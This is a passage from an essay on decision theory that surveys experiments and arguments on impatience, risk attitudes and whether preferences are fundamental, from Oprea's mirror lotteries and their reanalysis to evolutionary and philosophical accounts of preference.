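She takes the 50 dollars only in the first row, where most people also took it. She would also change her mind if she planned to wait for the 55 dollars and then reweighed the remaining risks in week 26. If she used ordinary probabilities, the 5% risk would make 55 dollars in four weeks worth 52.25, and she would always wait. Her impatience comes from the risk that the delay creates, combined with an attitude to risk that violates the independence axiom.

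Reddinger tested the same idea with real work. Participants divided 360 short counting tasks between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose two days before the first Wednesday and again that day, just before the work began. In the choices he compares, every five tasks put off became four later. He measures impatience by a factor β that multiplies the weight given to anything not immediate. A β of 1 means no extra weight on the present, and a lower β means more temptation to put work off. He found a β of 1.009 when each choice had only a 10% chance of taking effect, and 0.581 when the choice made on the first Wednesday was certain to take effect.

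This is a change of mind about the same work, so Sozou's hazard can't explain it. The growth of participants' money can't explain it either, because their pay did not depend on how they divided the tasks. However, the estimate is unusually low. Reddinger cites a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) that puts β between 0.90 and 0.99 for work and finds no such effect for money. Most of the experiments behind those figures probably used choices that might not count. On Reddinger's account, this would hide the effect, but one experiment is not enough to establish that it does. Some apparent impatience may also come from mistakes in judging delayed rewards.

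Risk can also make people look impatient when they do not have to wait at all. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, had 20 people play farmers who could sell a product at once for a fixed price or at a later week's market price. The weeks were only rounds of the game, and everyone received any bonus at the end of the same session. People discounted later sales more when the product's price fluctuated more. Two further experiments, one with delays of up to four months, gave the same result. Apart from some smaller terms, their model says that a person will accept an immediate price x in place of an expected price X after a delay t when

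$$\frac{x}{X}=\frac{1}{1+Kt}\cdot\frac{1}{1+m\sigma^2 t}.$$

The market determines σ², the rate at which uncertainty about the price grows. Two other quantities differ between people: m is how much a person dislikes that uncertainty, and K is any discounting that the fluctuations do not explain. Steadier prices would make everyone with a positive m more patient, but someone with a high K would still be in a hurry to sell.

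## The case for and against treating preferences as fundamental

In the farming game, the market does not explain why m and K differ between sellers. The other derivations also leave something unexplained, such as how bad eviction would be for the tenant or why a Kelly bettor wants to end ahead. Some people conclude that every account of choice must rest on a preference. Others think that knowing more about people's circumstances would explain the rest, or that much of it consists of mistakes.

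### What a utility function can explain

One argument for treating preferences as fundamental starts from representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

1. The theorem takes an agent's ranking of gambles as given and constructs her utility function from it.
2. A function constructed in this way only records the ranking.
3. A record cannot explain what it records or show that it is wrong.
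4. Therefore, utility cannot explain or correct preferences.

The argument that utility cannot explain preference is mostly right. The traveller's utility of 0.75 for Bangkok summarises her indifference between Bangkok and a lottery, so it cannot be the reason for that indifference. But her preference may still have another explanation that the theorem leaves out, such as a friend in Cardiff.

A recent theorem shows how much a ranking can leave open. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, start from a person's ranking of all lotteries and ask when it takes the form

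$$V(P)=\sum_x P(x)\,u(x)-c(P),$$

where the extra term c depends only on how the lottery divides up the probabilities, and not on the prizes. In one special case, c depends only on the number of different prizes.

Suppose a woman's utility is linear in dollars, except that each possible payoff beyond the first lowers a lottery's value to her by $2. An even chance of $99.99 or nothing is worth about $48 to her. If the prize rises to $100 in half of the winning cases, the lottery has three possible payoffs instead of two, and its value falls to about $46. She prefers the first lottery, although the second never pays less and sometimes pays a cent more.

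The formula represents this choice as a preference. We cannot tell from it whether she dislikes long lists of prizes or was confused by this one, since both would produce the same ranking. If she was confused, she may be glad to have the two lotteries explained to her. She may also accept a general rule that her choices violate. Dong and Mononen cite a 2022 experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82% of participants wanted their choices to satisfy one of the paper's axioms, under which replacing a part shared by two lotteries should not change their order. Anyone who endorses such a rule and then violates it has her own reason to reconsider. So a record of someone's preferences can help correct them, provided she wants them to be consistent.

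### The regress argument

A stronger argument applies to derivations of every kind:

1. The odds, the horizon and the other constraints do not determine a choice unless the agent has an objective.
2. Her objective is a preference.
3. Deriving that objective requires a further objective, and this cannot go on forever.
4. Therefore, some preference is primitive.

The first premise holds for every derivation so far. If a coin flip either adds 50% to the stake or removes 40% of it, the best stake is 50%, 25% or 12.5% of wealth, depending on the player's utility function. Nothing about the coin is a reason to choose one of these functions over the others.

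The second premise conflates goals with preferences. A goal is something to achieve, such as catching the bus, whereas a preference ranks options, including gambles. When only two outcomes matter, the difference is small, because anyone who would rather catch the bus than miss it, and who prefers a better chance of catching it to a worse one, can rank every gamble. This is why a goal alone was enough to produce detailed advice in the examples of the bus fare and the bird's need for food. With three outcomes, a goal is no longer enough. The goal of being richer ranks 150 dollars above 100 and 100 above 60, but it doesn't determine whether to exchange 100 dollars for an even chance of 150 or 60. Arguments from long-run growth avoid this difficulty by considering a series so long that one policy almost certainly ends ahead, but an investor with only forty years still has to weigh the chances.

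The objective also need not be the agent's own. A biologist can derive a junco's choices from its chance of surviving the night without assuming that the bird wants to survive. Survival is the biologist's standard for judging the behaviour, and natural selection explains why the behaviour tends to meet it.

The third premise assumes that only another objective can explain an objective. That is true of a calculation, where a ranking of policies has to come from a ranking of something else. But things that aren't objectives, such as an upbringing, an illness or an evolutionary history, can also explain why someone wants something.

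The argument therefore shows only that every calculation of what to choose must assume some ranking, which is primitive in the formal sense. Different calculations can assume different rankings. The tenant's wish for 60 dollars is the starting point of one calculation, but in another it follows from her wish to keep her home. The assumed ranking may also have an explanation.

### Natural selection

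If one attitude to risk leads to more descendants than another, and children inherit their parents' attitudes, it will spread whether or not anyone wants it to. This kind of explanation traces attitudes to risk back to natural selection, a process that has no preferences.

Collins uses the coin to work out which attitude would spread. One type of creature always has exactly one offspring. Another type gambles and has an average of 1.5 offspring after heads and 0.6 after tails. Each gambler faces the same odds whether it has its own coin or shares one with all the other gamblers, but the growth of their population depends on which it is. If each has its own coin, about half of them win in every generation, so their number grows by nearly 5% a generation and they soon outnumber the cautious type. If they share one coin, their number rises by half or falls by 40% each generation, and in the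 long run it shrinks by about 5% a generation.

In general, let R be the number of offspring an individual has and Z be whatever the whole population experiences together, such as the weather. In a large population, individual luck averages out within each generation, so the long-run growth rate of a type is

$$g=\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\ln \mathbb{E}(R\mid Z)\right].$$

If all risk is individual, a lineage's long-run growth rate is the logarithm of its expected number of offspring, so selection favours the highest expected number. If all risk is shared, the growth rate is the expected logarithm of the number of offspring, so selection favours the same caution as Kelly betting. The economist Arthur Robson analysed this difference in 1996.

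Another of Collins's examples, taken from the economist Andrew Lo, shows that no individual needs to want growth. Imaginary animals breed once, in a valley or on a plateau, and have three offspring each. In sunny years, three out of every four, all the young on the plateau die. In rainy years, all the young in the valley drown. An animal that breeds in the valley has 2.25 surviving offspring on average, compared with 0.75 on the plateau. But if they all breed in the valley, the first rainy year wipes them out. The population grows fastest, typically by about 71% a generation, if three quarters breed in the valley and the rest on the plateau.

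Collins uses a calculation by the biologist Alan Grafen to argue that the animals on the plateau are not sacrificing themselves for the species. Young born on the plateau survive only when most of the others have drowned, so they then make up a larger share of the next generation. With a three-to-one split, an animal in either place can expect its offspring to make up the same share of the population.

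These results concern numbers of descendants, but caution about money may have a different source. Suppose someone can raise, on average, two children with one unit of wealth, three with two units and 3.5 with three. An even chance of one or three units gives her an average of 2.75 children, while two units for certain give her three. Selection would favour refusing this gamble even if all risk were individual.

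So selection can explain why people have an attitude to risk without assuming that anyone prefers growth. Whether it explains people's attitudes today depends on how much of their ancestors' risk was shared, which we cannot learn from simulations. Chance also affects whether a type spreads. In Collins's 10,000 simulations of a gambling type that starts with a single individual, the type failed to spread 70% of the time, even though every gambler had its own coin.

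Knowing what selection favoured also does not establish what a person wants now. People who use contraception have inherited desires that spread because they led to children, and they can satisfy those desires without wanting children. A person could likewise have an attitude to risk without caring about the effect that made it spread. Suppose a woman can toss her own coin for money or accept the result of one toss for her whole town. Her own prospects are the same either way. If selection has made her wary of shared risks, she may dislike the town's toss, but this gives her no reason to think it worse for her. If she minds being poorer than her neighbours, she may even prefer it, because they would all lose together. She cannot work out which of these feelings to act on from the history of her preference.

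### Holding tastes fixed

Some economists have tried to explain behavior with fewer assumptions by holding preferences fixed and looking for differences in circumstances. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes are stable over time and similar among people. They object that economists who attribute behavior to a difference in tastes stop there and leave the problem to someone else. An economist who assumes constant tastes has to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove this assumption directly and say that the choice between the two approaches should depend on which gives more useful results.

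Stigler and Becker's best-known example is music. The more good music some people hear, the more of it they want, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that people want musical appreciation, which they produce from time and skill. Listening builds skill, so each later hour produces more appreciation, and people can choose to listen more even if their tastes stay the same.

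Suppose practice doubles the appreciation a listener gets from an hour of music, so each unit of appreciation takes half as long. If her demand is elastic enough that she then wants four times as much appreciation, she will spend twice as many hours listening. Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. If a unit of euphoria comes to require twice as much heroin, and the user cuts her euphoria by only about 29%, she will use about 41% more of the drug even though her tastes have not changed.

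The account has implications that simply assuming a change in taste does not. It implies that a tax will reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good only slightly but will have a large effect on the use of a beneficially addictive one. It could also explain why educated people listen to more of certain kinds of music, if education makes it easier to acquire the skill of appreciating them.

However, nobody observes this kind of musical skill directly, so a theorist who is free to assume any amount of it can explain a change in listening as easily as one who is free to assume a change of taste. The same identification problem arose with thresholds. The proposal gains support only where there is separate evidence about the skill or its predictions about prices prove correct.

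The theory also relies on tastes. Whether people listen to more music or use more drugs as they gain experience depends on how strongly they respond to the cost of appreciation or euphoria, and that response comes from the utility function. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes tastes as both intractable and indispensable to economics, since tastes and expectations together determine choice. Stigler and Becker make tastes easier to handle by assuming that everyone has the same ones. They also hold that consistently stable preferences would include no time preference, so all impatience would have to come from people's circumstances. The experiments on delay have not shown that circumstances explain all impatience.

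### Do fitted preferences predict anything?

In *Risky Curves*, Friedman, Isaac and colleagues (2014) argue that a theory of preferences should be judged by how well it predicts new choices, because a theory with enough free parameters can fit any set of choices. They argue that estimates of risk aversion vary too much between settings to pass this test. They therefore recommend explaining choices by the opportunities people face, which researchers may be able to observe.

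Friedman and colleagues compare utility functions to phlogiston, the fluid that chemists once used to explain burning. Phlogiston seemed to need positive mass in some materials and negative mass in others, but supporters of the theory could always fit the data by letting its mass depend on the context. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, has the same freedom in Friedman and colleagues' view, with at least six free parameters by their count. Expected utility with one parameter, or even the plain average payoff, often does better once statisticians penalise each theory for its number of parameters.

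Friedman and colleagues' alternative can explain some apparent risk aversion without a curved utility function. Suppose a woman earns 50,000 dollars and pays 20% tax on income up to that amount and 40% on anything above it. She is offered a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 10,000 dollars before tax. If she wins, she keeps 6,000, and if she loses, she is 8,000 worse off. She will refuse the bet if she cares only about her average income after tax. An observer who ignores the tax will think she is cautious, and will be puzzled when she accepts the same bet at an income of 30,000 dollars. Friedman and colleagues mention that bankruptcy and other indirect consequences can have similar effects.

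Their approach still assumes that she wants more after-tax income, and they call it interim because they know of no complete theory to replace expected utility. But the complaint about prediction is serious, and the experiments on additive and compounding wealth support it. An η of about 0.1 from one session would have predicted the same people's choices in the other session very poorly.

The best reply is that differences between people can last even when the estimated numbers change. If one person's η rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while another's rises from 0.2 to 1.3, neither number carries over to the new setting, but we can still predict who will be more cautious. The correlation of 0.44 between the two sessions supports this, although a correlation of that size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The study of people in 30 countries, which Doctor and colleagues cited against Peters,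 also found clear differences between individuals. Such findings count against the view that everyone has the same preferences and differs only in circumstances. However, people can also differ consistently in how they misunderstand a question, so stable differences in choices do not necessarily reflect different preferences.

### Risky choices without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether familiar attitudes to risk depend on risk at all. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. The lottery version would pay the contents of one box chosen at random, while the "mirror" version would pay the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Participants said how much each version was worth to them.

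With lotteries, people usually overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and they do the reverse with losses. Economists normally attribute this "fourfold pattern" to probability weighting, and people's reluctance to accept mixed gambles to loss aversion. Oprea found both patterns in the mirrors, with the fourfold pattern about 97% as strong as in the lotteries and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

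No attitude to risk can justify taking 18 dollars instead of a certain 22.50. Oprea infers that much of the same behaviour in lotteries is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to value. This inference requires the errors in the lotteries and in their riskless versions, called mirrors, to have the same cause. If participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries, they may have applied a genuine attitude to risk where it did not belong.

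On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn presented a reanalysis he did with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, but valuations of the lotteries still followed the usual pattern. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

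Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can imitate the fourfold pattern. If people pick numbers at random between $0 and $25, their average answer will be $12.50, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) shows that the pattern survives in the mirrors for participants who made no comprehension errors if one uses the mean instead of the median. About three quarters of these participants' errors on the mirrors were in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained strong. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer mistakes as they went on.

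Both sides can be right about their statistics. Suppose 60% of a group correctly value a mirror at $2.50 and the other 40% guess, with their guesses averaging $12.50. The median valuation is then $2.50, but the mean is $6.50. Guessing could also produce the correlation if the same people guess in both versions. This would support Oprea's claim that mistakes affect measured attitudes to risk, but not the stronger claim that most people have no such attitudes.

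In a larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the confusion in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They studied caution about small bets and the *common-ratio effect*, in which people prefer a certain 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000 but reverse their choice when both chances are a quarter as large. Among people who understood that the riskless tasks were riskless, these patterns were much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the lotteries. The earlier similarity seems to have arisen mainly because people mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues studied different patterns from Oprea's, so they do not refute every part of his result, but they show that a match between the two kinds of task is not enough to classify a risky choice as a mistake.

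Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea make a parallel case about delay. They found similar patterns when people valued delayed payments and when they valued payments that shrank repeatedly but arrived immediately. According to Bernheim and colleagues, Enke, Graeber and Oprea conclude that hyperbolic discounting in experiments with money is a mistake, partly because it is associated with low confidence. But people can lack confidence for several reasons. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident about a risky choice, the most important reason suggested a poor decision in only 22% of cases. In half of cases, it was that the chosen option was risky. People may have similar reasons to feel unsure about a delayed payment, though this experiment did not test that.

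Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, thinks that much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word for the ranking that matters to a person's welfare, while economists often use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that probability weighting and loss aversion were rational, and they based their theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, which involves no risk. Wakker therefore sees the results from the mirrors as support for prospect theory. He is right that a mistaken pattern can still be a real feature of how people choose, but an adviser investing another person's savings must still decide whether to respect that pattern.

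### Noise and constructed preferences

Some apparent preferences may be a sensible way of coping with imprecise mental computation. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues consider someone who wants only the highest average reward but makes random errors when comparing options. She gets a higher average reward if she compresses both amounts and probabilities before comparing them.

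Taking square roots shows why. Suppose one gamble offers a 20% chance of 0.2 pounds and another offers a 10% chance of 0.1 pounds. Their average payoffs are 0.04 and 0.01, so an error of just over 0.03 could reverse their ranking. If she takes the square root of each amount and probability before multiplying, the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.1. Taking square roots narrows the gap between large payoffs, but most of the gambles in their calculation have small ones.

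In experiments by Juechems and colleagues, 200 people chose between gambles. Some received the outcome of the gamble they chose, and others received its average payoff for certain. The best-fitting curve for money was compressed in both groups, so a compressed curve alone does not show that people dislike risk. But the researchers could derive the usual form of probability weighting only by adding to the objective a wish to avoid uncertainty, which is itself a preference about risk.

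Other psychologists doubt that people have settled preferences for an experimenter to measure. One reason is the reversal between choices and prices, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began studying in 1971 and which also appeared with Wedell and Bockenholt's lotteries. On one interpretation, people construct a preference when asked for it, and how they are asked influences the result. DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that people's choices still depend on whether the wording mentions gains or losses, even when both descriptions give all the outcomes.

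However, random error can make stable preferences look constructed. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer the safer of two bets and 40 prefer the riskier one. When they choose between the bets, 90% of the first group and 40% of the second pick the safer one, for a total of 70 people. When they price the bets, 55% of the first group and 10% of the second price the safer one higher, for a total of 37. The 100 people as a group appear to reverse their preference, even though each person is more likely than not to give the answer that fits her own preference in each task.

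In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues work out which results stable preferences could produce and compare them with the results of 747 experiments. In 70% to 80% of the experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when stating values. But 80% to 90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

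This is a weak test, because stable preferences combined with enough noise allow a very wide range of results. O'Donoghue and colleagues had more detailed data for 424 of the experiments, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. With added assumptions about how preferences and errors vary, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious in about half the groups, and valuations were more cautious in the other half. The added assumptions could be wrong. If they are roughly right, though, the method of asking changes what people appear to prefer, and no simple correction would turn one kind of answer into the other.

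### Preferences as judgements

If people construct some preferences on the spot, it helps to know what they construct them from. The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a preference as an overall comparative judgement, in which a person compares options in every respect she thinks relevant. On this account, a preference is more than a liking. The tenant may enjoy gambling and still prefer to keep her money, because she has also considered the rent.

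Such judgements take effort and can go wrong. A participant who mistakes a mirror for a lottery has compared the wrong things, so pointing out the error gives her a reason to change her mind. Hausman's account therefore fits the evidence that people lack ready-made rankings of unfamiliar gambles.

Dietrich and List, who defended the view that preferences are real mental phenomena, have also proposed a formal account of how reasons produce preferences. Only some of an option's properties motivate a given person. Let M(x) be the set of properties of option x that motivate her. She prefers x to y when she gives M(x) more weight than M(y). Her preferences can change because different properties come to motivate her, while the weight she gives each set of properties stays the same.

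Suppose the woman who accepts one toss of the coin but refuses a hundred had at first agreed to the hundred, because only the average gain motivated her. Someone then showed her that the typical player loses nearly everything. The likely loss now motivates her too, and she refuses because she gives it more weight than the average gain. Her preference has changed, though the coin and her way of weighing reasons have not.

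A theorist who could freely choose both the motivating properties and their weights could explain almost any choice. Dietrich and List limit this freedom with two conditions. The agent must be indifferent between options with the same motivating properties, and a property that begins to motivate her cannot change her ranking of two options that both lack it. Learning about the typical player's losses could therefore change her view of the hundred tosses, but not her ranking of two safe bank accounts.

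Hausman agrees with Dietrich and List that preferences have reasons behind them, so on either account one can ask a person why she prefers something and sometimes change her mind. Dietrich and List's explanation stops at the weights she gives to sets of reasons, which their theory takes as given. Someone else could see the same figures for the hundred tosses, give more weight to the small chance of an enormous fortune, and accept the bet.
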